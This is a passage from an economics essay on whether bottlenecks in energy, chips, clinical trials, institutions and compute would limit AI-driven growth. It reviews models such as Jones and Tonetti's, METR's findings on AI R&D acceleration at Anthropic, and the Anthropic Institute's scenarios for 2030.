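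Laws, licences and professional customs can keep people doing a task after machines can do it. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that the American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by regulators, yet radiologists are in higher demand than ever, with backlogs of over a month at some hospitals. This is partly because radiologists also check patients' histories, judge urgency, talk to colleagues and sign reports, and partly because an ageing population needs more scans. The case is good evidence that automating a task may leave the job intact, but these other causes make it hard to tell how much the rules contributed.

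Legal restrictions are in principle the easiest limit to remove, since a government can change a rule faster than engineers can build a dexterous hand. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that restrictions would hold against gains this large. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, Britain tried to stop skilled workers and textile machinery from leaving the country, but smugglers got both out, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI rules to work like nuclear arms control, which slows the spread of weapons without stopping it.

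The comparison fits AI development better than local services. A country can't easily stop its rivals from building AI, but it can require a human judge in its own courts for as long as voters want one. As everything else gets cheaper, keeping such a rule costs more, and the profession it protects earns more. That profession then has more money to defend the rule and more reason to do so.

People may also keep some decisions for themselves because they don't trust AI systems to behave as intended. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that if people kept a quarter of all tasks for this reason and σ were about one third, explosive growth could quite plausibly be prevented. Such a bottleneck would itself be a safety measure, but it would last only as long as firms and governments resisted the temptation to remove it.

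## Can energy, chips and physical experiments hold AI back?

Machines that could do every human task would still need electricity, chips and raw materials, and the speed of natural processes would still limit some of their work. In most accounts of explosive growth, AI produces inventions far faster than people do, so it matters whether these limits would slow research.

### Research with slow steps in it

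Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much AI could speed up progress in a given field, such as cancer drugs or software. He and Charles Jones, Tonetti's co-author, both worked on the model by Aghion and colleagues. Benjamin Jones treats research as a set of tasks divided between people and machines, and he counts microscopes and particle accelerators as machines along with AI.

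Suppose the machines become infinitely good at what they do and also take over some of the researchers' work. For each dollar of research spending, progress then speeds up by a factor of

(1/(ρ(1 − s)))^(1/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of research spending that now goes to things other than researchers' pay, ρ is the fraction of their current tasks that researchers keep, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks.

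In American statistics, s is about a third. If σ is 0.5 and researchers keep all their tasks, the formula gives 1.5², or 2.25. One factor of 1.5 is the gain from Jones and Tonetti's formula. The other comes from the budget, because a laboratory that no longer pays for machine work can spend the money on more people. A single laboratory could probably find those people, but if every laboratory tried at once, salaries would rise and the gain would be closer to 1.5.

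The table shows the speed-up when machines also take over some of the researchers' tasks. One column uses Benjamin Jones's value, σ = 0.5, and the other applies his formula with Jones and Tonetti's value.

| Researchers' tasks that machines take over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.7 | 4 |
| 50% | 4.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 18 | 56 |
| 90% | 48 | 225 |

These ceilings are generous, since progress would reach them only if every telescope and centrifuge became infinitely productive along with the AI. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and researchers keep all of theirs, even unlimited AI speeds up progress by a factor of just 1.44. A tenfold speed-up, Benjamin Jones's threshold for "transformative" AI, requires machines to take over about half of what researchers do now, however productive the machines are. If machines took over 80%, they would need to become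 only about ten times more productive to reach that threshold. The lower rows help explain why growth can explode despite bottlenecks in some models reviewed in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), provided automation spreads fast enough.

The evidence that σ is this low in research is suggestive. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones studied hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median equivalent to σ = 0.5. But they measured how people's contributions combine with each other, which may be a poor guide to how people combine with machines. Benjamin Jones also finds that vastly faster computers have not brought vastly faster progress in research, as Charles Jones finds for the wider economy. This is weaker evidence about machines that could choose the question and interpret the answer.

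In *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) divides research into four stages (choosing questions, generating ideas, designing tests and testing) and multiplies them together. He concludes that a bottleneck at any stage constrains the whole. But multiplying the stages makes bottlenecks less severe than Benjamin Jones assumes, because ten times as many good ideas would produce ten times the results even if testing stayed the same. This assumption would suit a field where testing is cheap. Benjamin Jones expects the effects to vary widely by field, with potentially enormous gains in pure mathematics and software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, and modest gains in drug development and particle physics.

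He also expects progress to speed up more at first than in the long run, because discoveries get harder as a field advances. Because of Baumol's effect, faster progress in a few fields may not make the whole economy grow much faster, a problem he calls the "double bottleneck". Even so, he calculates that raising productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% a year would make people about 50 times richer in 150 years.

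### Clinical trials and the spread of new ideas

Moderna and American government scientists settled the design of their Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Most of the eleven months went on testing and manufacturing, so an AI system that designed the vaccine in one second would have saved only a few days.

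Money can shorten part of the wait for trial results by paying for more patients. Suppose a cancer trial must record 300 deaths before doctors can tell whether a drug works, and 10% of patients die each year. A trial with 1,000 patients would take more than three years, but one with 3,000 would take one year. The Covid trials finished quickly partly because they enrolled tens of thousands of volunteers during a pandemic.

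More money cannot shorten some experiments. A drug meant to prevent dementia 20 years later takes about 20 years to test directly, even if the regulators in Cowen's example approve every application overnight. Researchers can sometimes measure an early sign instead. In trials of HIV drugs, they track the amount of virus in the blood rather than waiting for patients to fall ill. AI may find more such signs, but researchers have to check each one against what happens to patients years later, which takes another long trial unless old medical records already contain the data.

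People also cause delays. The questionnaire in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) asks respondents to rate several limits, including the need for agreement among collaborators and others whose consent a project requires.

A finished invention then has to spread to the firms that could use it, a process economists call diffusion. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, doubts that a shortage of ideas is holding growth back. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* observes that growth models predict more growth from more researchers, but that the economy has already added a great many. If researchers' efficiency is not the problem, EIG suggests looking at trends that affect all firms, such as an ageing population and the slower spread of ideas from the most productive firms to the rest. On this account, many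 new inventions from AI would raise productivity at a few leading companies and take much longer to reach other firms. This argument is fairly convincing about the next decade, but less so about a world in which AI systems could also found and run the competing firms.

### Can AI research run short of computing power?

AI research doesn't have to wait for patients, as medical research often does. Researchers can test a new training method by training a model with it, and how long they wait depends largely on how many chips are free. If AI systems take over this work, each generation could help build a better one, in a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI's collective research ability will keep growing by many orders of magnitude. There is disagreement about how far the loop could run without a matching increase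 in computing power, or compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies several shortages that might stall recursive self-improvement. Labs could have too few people to make good use of their AI researchers, or too little data to train on. They could also run short of compute for experiments, for running the AI researchers or for training the finished model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also notes that artificial researchers would still have to run experiments, but doubts that the effect of adding hundreds of thousands or millions of them would be negligible.

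The need for human labor is a fairly loose limit on AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates that if AI does a fraction α of research tasks and people do the rest, unlimited compute raises research capacity to at most 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)) times what the human staff could achieve alone, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.5, automating 90% of the tasks allows a hundredfold increase. A shortage of compute for experiments is the more serious worry.

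Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate of how easily AI companies can substitute researchers for compute, and got opposite answers from two methods. Their baseline counts all research compute alike and finds that researchers and compute are strong substitutes. Automated researchers could then make up for a shortage of chips, and an intelligence explosion would be plausible. Their alternative accounts for the fact that experiments on the most advanced models keep getting larger. A company with ten times as many chips can run no more of these experiments if each needs ten times the compute. In that version the elasticity of substitution (σ) is about zero, so a thousand times as many researchers would achieve almost nothing more without additional chips.

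Which version is right depends on whether lessons from small experiments carry over to the largest models. Whitfill and Wu had limited data, particularly on research compute and wages, so their estimates cannot settle the question. Between the two extremes, small changes in σ make a large difference. Suppose researchers and compute each account for half the cost of AI research. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited researchers with a fixed stock of chips would make progress 2 times faster if σ is 0.5, 4 times faster if it is two thirds, and about 500 times faster if it is 0.9.

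Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, replied to the compute argument in a 2025 essay, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* He doubts that estimates of σ from ordinary industries, where the mix of inputs changes modestly, apply when research labour grows enormously. Abundant AI researchers could get more out of each experiment by designing it better and stopping it early if it was failing. Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, and labs can improve AI in many ways, some of which need little compute. He concludes that compute would probably slow an intelligence explosion only in its later stages.

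The reply that experiments will need less compute is strong for reproducing today's models. It is weaker for surpassing them if useful experiments grow along with the best models, as in Whitfill and Wu's alternative. Davidson's reply that experiments can be better designed doesn't have that weakness, but nobody knew in 2025 how much this would help.

### METR's reports of November 2026

Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, have since spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence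 interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters thought it unlikely that six years of AI progress would soon happen in two. AI forecasting experts put the chance of that threefold speed-up at 20%, and forecasters chosen for their general record put it at 8%.

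Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress in AI comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If algorithms alone account for the doubling, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments, which she weights equally, so researchers would need to do 4–9 times as much work. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates a speed-up of about ten times, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally.

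In Cotra's calculation, limited compute slows progress but doesn't cap it. A tenfold increase in labour speeds up progress by much less than tenfold, but more labour always helps. If σ were 0.5 or less and spending on labour and compute were equal, no amount of extra labour could have more than doubled the rate at which algorithms improve. If Cotra is right about the size of the speed-up and its cause, Whitfill and Wu's estimate that σ is zero cannot be correct for AI research at Anthropic in 2026.

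The size and the cause are open to dispute. Kwa (2026), also at METR, argues that the effect is large. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and he infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

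Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that part of the acceleration came from extra compute for experiments, which is separate from the compute Anthropic uses to train its final models. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they suddenly have more ideas to test. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling progress takes 3.5 times the labour if experimental compute stays fixed, but only twice the labour if compute also doubles. Counting the extra compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, but he infers the increase in compute from Anthropic's incentives and did not observe it. If he is right, the acceleration is evidence that compute matters, because Anthropic needed more of it to benefit from its AI researchers.

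In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests an explanation that doesn't depend on help from AI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company may have had one speed-up from the same technique, at different times. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April 2026 and credited reasoning models. But METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. When it included models from all developers, its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic fell from 1.9 to 1.4.

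*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct published evidence on the question, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot see the reasons for METR's conclusion. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, and people still did some essential research tasks. The index measures well-specified tasks, which makes it a poor test of Benjamin Jones's slow steps, such as laboratory work.

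OpenAI's figures are more dramatic but harder to interpret. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on company code they had not seen in training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

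This does not show that AI caused the improvement. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research along with a lot of unused compute. If so, the curve shows a bottleneck easing once the company used that compute, and extrapolating the new slope would be a mistake. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks that much of the recent acceleration in AI research came from using compute more efficiently. That would support Davidson's argument, since labs that use chips more efficiently depend less on getting more of them.

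A seven-fold change in loss also does not mean that models became useful seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve in response to OpenAI's. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of OpenAI's capabilities show no such break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer answers.

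### Chips, power and money

AI companies can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world's supply of AI chips grows. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their compute faster than the world as a whole, which is possible while other firms hold most AI chips. If the leading labs used a quarter of the world's AI compute and tripled their use each year while the world's stock doubled, they would be using all of it in under four years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as chip production allowed.

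According to Epoch AI, investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital spending for the year, and Tom's Hardware put their total for 2025 at about $410 billion. The world economy produces about $120 trillion a year, and roughly a quarter of that goes to investment of all kinds. If AI spending doubled every year from $1 trillion, it would exceed all of the world's present investment within about five years. So growth in AI spending has to slow before then, unless AI makes the economy much larger. The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were investing more cash than their businesses generated.

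A surge in demand for AI can raise the price of chips at once, but producing many more of them takes several years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Electricity is scarcer in particular places than in the world as a whole. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and expected their use to more than double by 2030. Solar panels installed worldwide in 2024 can generate more than 415 terawatt-hours a year. But a data centre needs its power at one site, day and night, and getting new power lines and generators can take years. Some companies find faster ways to get power.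 In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI got 100,000 chips running in Memphis in about four months, partly by bringing in gas turbines.

Land is also a local difficulty. Solar farms averaging 8 watts per square metre could supply all the electricity the world now uses from about 0.3% of its land, but residents may not want solar farms or data centres nearby.

Each of these constraints can slow AI for years, and several together could slow it a good deal. But each comes from the time it takes to build things people already know how to build, so each loosens as the building goes on. Robots that could build power stations and chip plants would shorten the delays further.

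### Limits that bind for good

Building more cannot remove physical limits, and the limit on energy is the easiest to calculate. People use energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts, while the Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight. Heat sets a nearer limit, because nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. If machines used about 70 times as much energy as people use today, and it came from sources such as nuclear power, their heat alone would warm the planet about as strongly as human changes to the atmosphere do now. The table shows how long growth could continue before reaching these levels if energy use rose as fast as the economy.

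| Level of energy use | Multiple of today's | Growth of 2% a year | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat matches present human warming | 70 | 215 years | 45 years | 16 years |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 8,700 | 460 years | 95 years | 35 years |
| The Sun's entire output | 19 trillion | 1,500 years | 320 years | 120 years |

At ordinary growth rates, these limits are centuries away. At 30% a year, the economy would reach the first in 16 years, so explosive growth confined to the Earth could only be temporary, although output could multiply many times before it ended. The limits would probably arrive later than the table suggests, because economies tend to get more output from each unit of energy as they grow richer.

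Physics also limits how little energy computing can use. Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An AI chip uses very roughly 10⁻¹² joules for one arithmetic operation. Even if each operation erases 10,000 bits, energy efficiency could improve about 30,000-fold before reaching this limit, though engineers may need something other than today's transistors to get most of that gain.

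The waiting time in a clinical trial is also permanent in a sense, since a 20-year effect takes 20 years to observe however rich the economy is. But the wait delays each result without limiting how many results arrive each year. A larger economy could start ten times as many trials this year and would have ten times as many results in 20 years.

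## How fast do forecasts that include bottlenecks expect growth to be?

Economists' forecasts that include bottlenecks range from less than a tenth of a percentage point of extra growth a year to infinite income before 2060. The highest forecast comes from Jones and Tonetti's paper on how weak links restrain growth. Economists disagree mostly about how many tasks AI will do and how fast it will improve, and less about how strongly bottlenecks limit growth.

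### The first estimates

*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists early forecasts. In March 2023, two Goldman Sachs economists expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. Two months later, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek expected it to add 2.8.

Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate was far lower, at under 0.1 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year for a decade. He estimated that firms would find it worthwhile to hand just under 5% of tasks to AI within ten years, and that they would cut costs on those tasks by about 14% on average. Multiplying the two gives a gain of roughly 0.7% over the whole decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied the same year that some of his inputs were too low. Using other published figures, they got 0.7 points a year, about ten times as much.

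Acemoglu and his critics disagreed about how much AI would do, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, hardly affects that disagreement. A 14% cost saving on 5% of the economy raises output by about 0.7% whether tasks are good or poor substitutes, because bottlenecks matter only when some tasks become many times cheaper than the rest. Acemoglu took his cost savings from trials of 2023 chatbots, so his figure is now mainly of historical interest.

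### One weak-link model, two futures

Jones and Tonetti's simulations extend much further into the future. In their model, a fixed fraction of output funds research, and the resulting ideas improve machines, which lets firms automate more tasks. This raises output, which funds more research. They call this loop a flywheel.

Both runs of the model set σ at 0.3. In the first, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in American private business since 1950. Annual growth in income per person rises slowly from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, as in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

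So with the same weak links, growth could continue much as it has in the past or explode. The outcome depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. It is roughly the percentage by which income per person rises for each 1% rise in total output, once the extra research has taken effect. Φ is 0.95 in the first run and 2.06 in the second.

Suppose total output grows 3% a year, with one point of that coming from population. If Φ is 0.95, this eventually supports 2.85% annual growth in income per person. Total output then grows 3.85%, which supports income growth of 3.66%. Each increase is smaller than the last, and income growth eventually settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth. With n at 1%, that is 19% a year, but growth rises so slowly that it has barely increased by 2075. If Φ is 2.06, each increase is larger than the last, and growth never settles.

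The long-run figure of 19% is sensitive to the assumptions. It would be 9% if Φ were 0.90, and about 6% if population grew by a third of a percent a year instead of 1%. A higher σ would raise it. With σ at 0.5 and automation at its historical pace, Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula gives a Φ of about 1.3, so growth would eventually explode even if machines improved no faster than before. But the next few decades would look much the same. In Jones and Tonetti's January draft, the feedback was strong enough for an explosion, and output in 2060 was still only 19% above trend.

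How fast machines improve matters much more by 2040, and it is hard to estimate. The lead of 9.5 points depends on ChatGPT's estimates of past automation. If automation in the computer industry was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the lead could be as small as 2 points. With σ at 0.5, it would be at least 14 points. The fast run also starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, which the American economy has not sustained since. The run is better read as showing what would happen once machines everywhere began to improve like computers, with its dates moved later.

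Jones's newer numbers are a little higher. His slides from May 2026 call the fast run "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the long-running trend toward denser computer chips. Growth in that run reaches 13%, up from almost 10% in the March paper, and Bayesian Investor dates that figure to 2040. The slow run hardly changed, with incomes in 2060 now 15% above trend.

Jones and Tonetti regard the two runs as extremes and expect something in between, but they don't give a probability for either. Bayesian Investor accepts the model's structure but disputes its inputs, and argues that the same equations should give growth of at least 30% by 2040 if robots can do general physical work by about 2030.

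### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Jones also co-wrote the most detailed short-range exercise, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which describes three possible American economies at the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic, a company that sells AI, published the paper in September with a note that the views are the authors' own. Korinek, Jones and colleagues call the scenarios illustrations, give no odds, and think that none of the three can yet be ruled out.

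| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 120% |
| Share of that work AI does without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
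| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment among office and professional workers (2.9% without AI) | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The first three rows are assumptions, and the others follow from them. The scenarios also differ in how easily displaced workers find new jobs and in how much new work AI creates for people, which is none in the extreme scenario.

AI's direct effect on productivity accounts for less than half of the GDP gain in each scenario. A multiplication much like Acemoglu's roughly reproduces this effect. In the extreme scenario, AI does 30% of tasks, and the gain on each is 0.8 in logarithms, which is the 120% in the table. Multiplying these by labour's 60% share of income gives about 14%, close to the 13.4% rise in TFP in the full model. Most of the GDP gain comes from investment, because firms respond to more productive AI by adding machines, buildings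 and chips until the capital stock is 56% larger than it would otherwise be.

How fast firms can add that capital is a physical bottleneck. In the extreme scenario, GDP would be 32% above the path without AI, but 21% above it if capital were much harder to expand and 43% above it if capital were unlimited.

Tasks are poor substitutes here too, though σ is 0.5, higher than in Jones and Tonetti's simulations. Since σ is the same in every column, the difference between 2.4% and 15.4% growth comes from the assumptions about AI and the labour market. Korinek and his co-authors estimate that AI did about 1.4% of the economy's tasks in mid-2026. The assumption that it reaches 30% by the start of 2030 requires a twentyfold increase in three and a half years. Cowen and others who stress slow institutions would presumably dispute that assumption first.

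The paper gives no reason to expect the 15.4% growth to last, either. The model has no robots, and faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Growth is high because AI is spreading through office work, and it would slow as AI ran out of office work to take over. Anthropic's public summary, *What will our economic future look like?*, says the extreme scenario would probably result from AI systems that improve themselves. In the model, that self-improvement is implicit in the assumption that AI gets better so quickly. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, so the model probably underestimates the effect of faster research.

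In the extreme scenario, pay follows Baumol's logic. Wages for electricians, carers and others whose work AI does not touch are 34% higher than they would have been without AI, while wages in office and professional work are 11.5% lower. Labour gets a smaller share of a larger economy, and total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been, so the owners of capital receive essentially the whole gain.

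Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will be powerful, although projecting 12% unemployment doesn't obviously serve that interest. A more practical worry is that the starting point relies on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to represent AI use in general. Korinek and colleagues publish their inputs and an online tool for changing them, so sceptics can try other numbers.

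### Coyle's criticism

Diane Coyle, a Cambridge economist, criticised the scenarios in remarks that Leam posted for the university's Bennett School on 3 December 2026. She complained that economists study productivity without asking what it is for. She argued that growth comes from problems people still want solved, and that a problem stops driving growth once technology has solved it.

Coyle's example is a monk copying manuscripts in 1450, when Europe produced perhaps 50,000 a year. Within 50 years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were producing millions of books a year. Printing now makes up about 0.5% of British GDP, though the monk might have concluded that it would drive all future growth. Electricity generation makes up about 2%. Coyle expects AI's share of GDP to shrink in the same way, as spending moves towards trust and human relationships.

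The scenarios already include part of this, since with σ at 0.5 people spend a smaller share of their income on whatever AI makes cheap. The model leaves out new wants, because new tasks appear in it only as extra work for people. New wants could raise growth if AI led to medicines that people valued highly, or lower it if people spent their extra income on one another's time.

A shrinking share also doesn't imply slow growth. Coyle cites William Nordhaus's finding that an hour of good reading light took about three hours of work to buy in the mid-nineteenth century and less than half a second by the late twentieth. People gained enormously even as lighting became a trivial expense. Her argument is a good reason to think an AI boom would end, but little reason to think one couldn't happen by 2030.

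### A model that allows explosive growth

Korinek and colleagues compare their extreme scenario with work on much faster growth, including GATE, a model that Ege Erdil and others built at Epoch AI in 2025. In GATE, AI takes over more tasks as the computing power used to develop and run it increases. The extra output pays for more chips and better algorithms, which allow AI to take over still more tasks. Growth can become explosive even though tasks remain poor substitutes for one another and raising investment quickly is costly for firms.

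GATE and the slow run of Jones and Tonetti's model both include weak links, but they differ in what sets the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from seventy years of machines taking over tasks, while in GATE it depends on how much computing full automation would need. Nobody has measured that amount, and estimates span many orders of magnitude. The historical record is better established, but it is useful only if AI resembles earlier machines.

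### What economists and the public expect

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, staff at AI companies, AI policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and members of the public. The median forecast in every group, including staff at AI companies, was growth of 2.5% a year. That is above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect over the medium run, but far below Moll and Imas's baseline of 4–5%.

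The researchers also asked the experts to suppose that AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks. In that case, the experts forecast growth of around 4%, with the share of adults working or looking for work falling from 62% to 55% by 2050. Growth is faster in the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, even though AI does only an eighth of the economy's tasks. Part of the gap may come from comparing a sustained rate with a single fast year, but the experts also seem to expect slower adoption or tighter bottlenecks than the model includes.

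Surveys of the public imply different growth rates depending on the questions asked. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues had a polling firm ask 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would replace workers, and how long displaced workers would take to find jobs. They did not ask for a growth forecast, but putting the answers into the model gave median growth of 5.3% in 2030, about twice what the public forecast when Karger and colleagues asked about growth directly.

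People may not work out what their views on AI imply for growth. They may also sense obstacles that the five questions miss. The gap between the direct forecasts and the model's is a reason for caution about both methods, since a direct forecast can be influenced by the habit of expecting 2% growth, and a model can turn several rough guesses into a number that looks precise.

### The American economy in 2026

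American output per hour grew 2.1% over the year, according to the latest Bureau of Labor Statistics figures. That is about the average since 1947 and the low end of its range over the past two years. Other recent figures look more dramatic. Axios reported in November that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. The International Business Times reported in December that pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in that quarter, which puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

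An annual rate of 4.3% means that the economy grew about 1.1% in three months. Growth also passed 4% in single quarters of 2014 and 2023, but did not stay there. According to Axios, the government raised its estimate partly because of business investment driven by the AI build-out. A data centre adds to GDP while it is being built, whether or not it ever makes anyone more productive. The boom shows that companies expect a large return from AI, but they could be wrong.

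Productivity growth is closer to what the forecasters disagree about, and 2.1% looks ordinary. If AI were already transforming the economy, output per hour would probably be rising faster. This doesn't rule out a later transformation, because even the extreme scenario has little effect so far. By the multiplication above, AI doing 1.4% of tasks would have raised productivity by a total of 0.25–0.4% by mid-2026, too little to distinguish from a year's ordinary variation. Almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027.

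A fall in workers' share of income would also fit several forecasts. The share falls in all three of the Anthropic Institute's scenarios, by between 0.6 and 15 percentage points. American workers' share also fell by somewhat more than four points in the four decades after 1980, before the current AI systems, so a further decline could have other causes. A decline also wouldn't show that weak links are about to disappear, since the share falls even in the modest scenario, where AI does only 4% of tasks.

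Evidence from the job market is also unclear. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports that employers blamed AI for about 40% of the layoffs they announced in May, compared with 4.5% across 2025. Total employment still grew that month, and the economist Jason Furman judged the overall effect to be "small to zero". Employers have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, so their explanations are weak evidence of the cause.

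Data on AI use may distinguish the scenarios sooner than GDP does. Starting from 1.4% of tasks in mid-2026, AI's share would have to grow about 1.35-fold a year to match the modest scenario, 1.85-fold for the substantial one and 2.4-fold for the extreme one. At those rates, it would reach about 2.6%, 4.8% or 8% by mid-2028. The starting figure is a rough estimate, so small differences in 2027 won't mean much, but a gap between 2.6% and 8% should be visible. Korinek and colleagues think it may become clear within a year or two which scenario is nearest. If it is the extreme one, growth will also be fast enough to win the bet against Moll.

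## Can AI become dangerous while the economy grows slowly?

AI could become dangerous even if the modest forecasts are right and American growth stays between 2% and 3% for another decade. Slow growth would suggest safety only if it meant that AI's abilities were also changing slowly, and GDP is weak evidence of that. GDP measures how much people value what the economy produces, and an ability can be dangerous while adding almost nothing to what people buy.

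### What GDP leaves out

Real GDP growth is the average growth of everything an economy produces, weighted by each item's share of spending. If software accounts for 2% of spending and its output grows 50% a year, it adds about one percentage point to growth. If its price then falls so far that it accounts for only 0.2% of spending, the same 50% growth adds about 0.1 percentage points.

An earlier essay by Coey (2025) takes this logic to its limit, using a version of Baumol's model with houses instead of concerts and code instead of radios. Growth again falls towards zero, although the economy produces more code every year. Coey points out that "zero growth" here is very different from an ordinary economy on the edge of recession, and concludes that people could be massively richer while growth stagnates.

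That conclusion is too strong for Coey's own example. Coey concedes in a footnote that growth, added up over the years, does track living standards if richer and poorer people would divide their budgets the same way, and in the example they would. With σ at 0.5, living standards there could rise at most fourfold, and GDP would capture the whole rise. But GDP figures would not show that the economy could now write a million times as much code, which anyone worried about what the code could do would need to know.

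New goods distort the figures too. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) cites a 1999 finding that American statisticians overstated telephone price inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because they were slow to include mobile phones. But even if statisticians counted every good perfectly and machines did all the work, GDP could still grow slowly. Suppose AI automates all production in an economy that had been growing 2% a year, and also makes possible a treatment that adds healthy years to people's lives. People soon have plenty of everything else, so they spend 97% of their income on treatments and 3% on all the older goods. If output of the older goods doubles every year while the number of treatments stays level, GDP still grows by about 2% a year.

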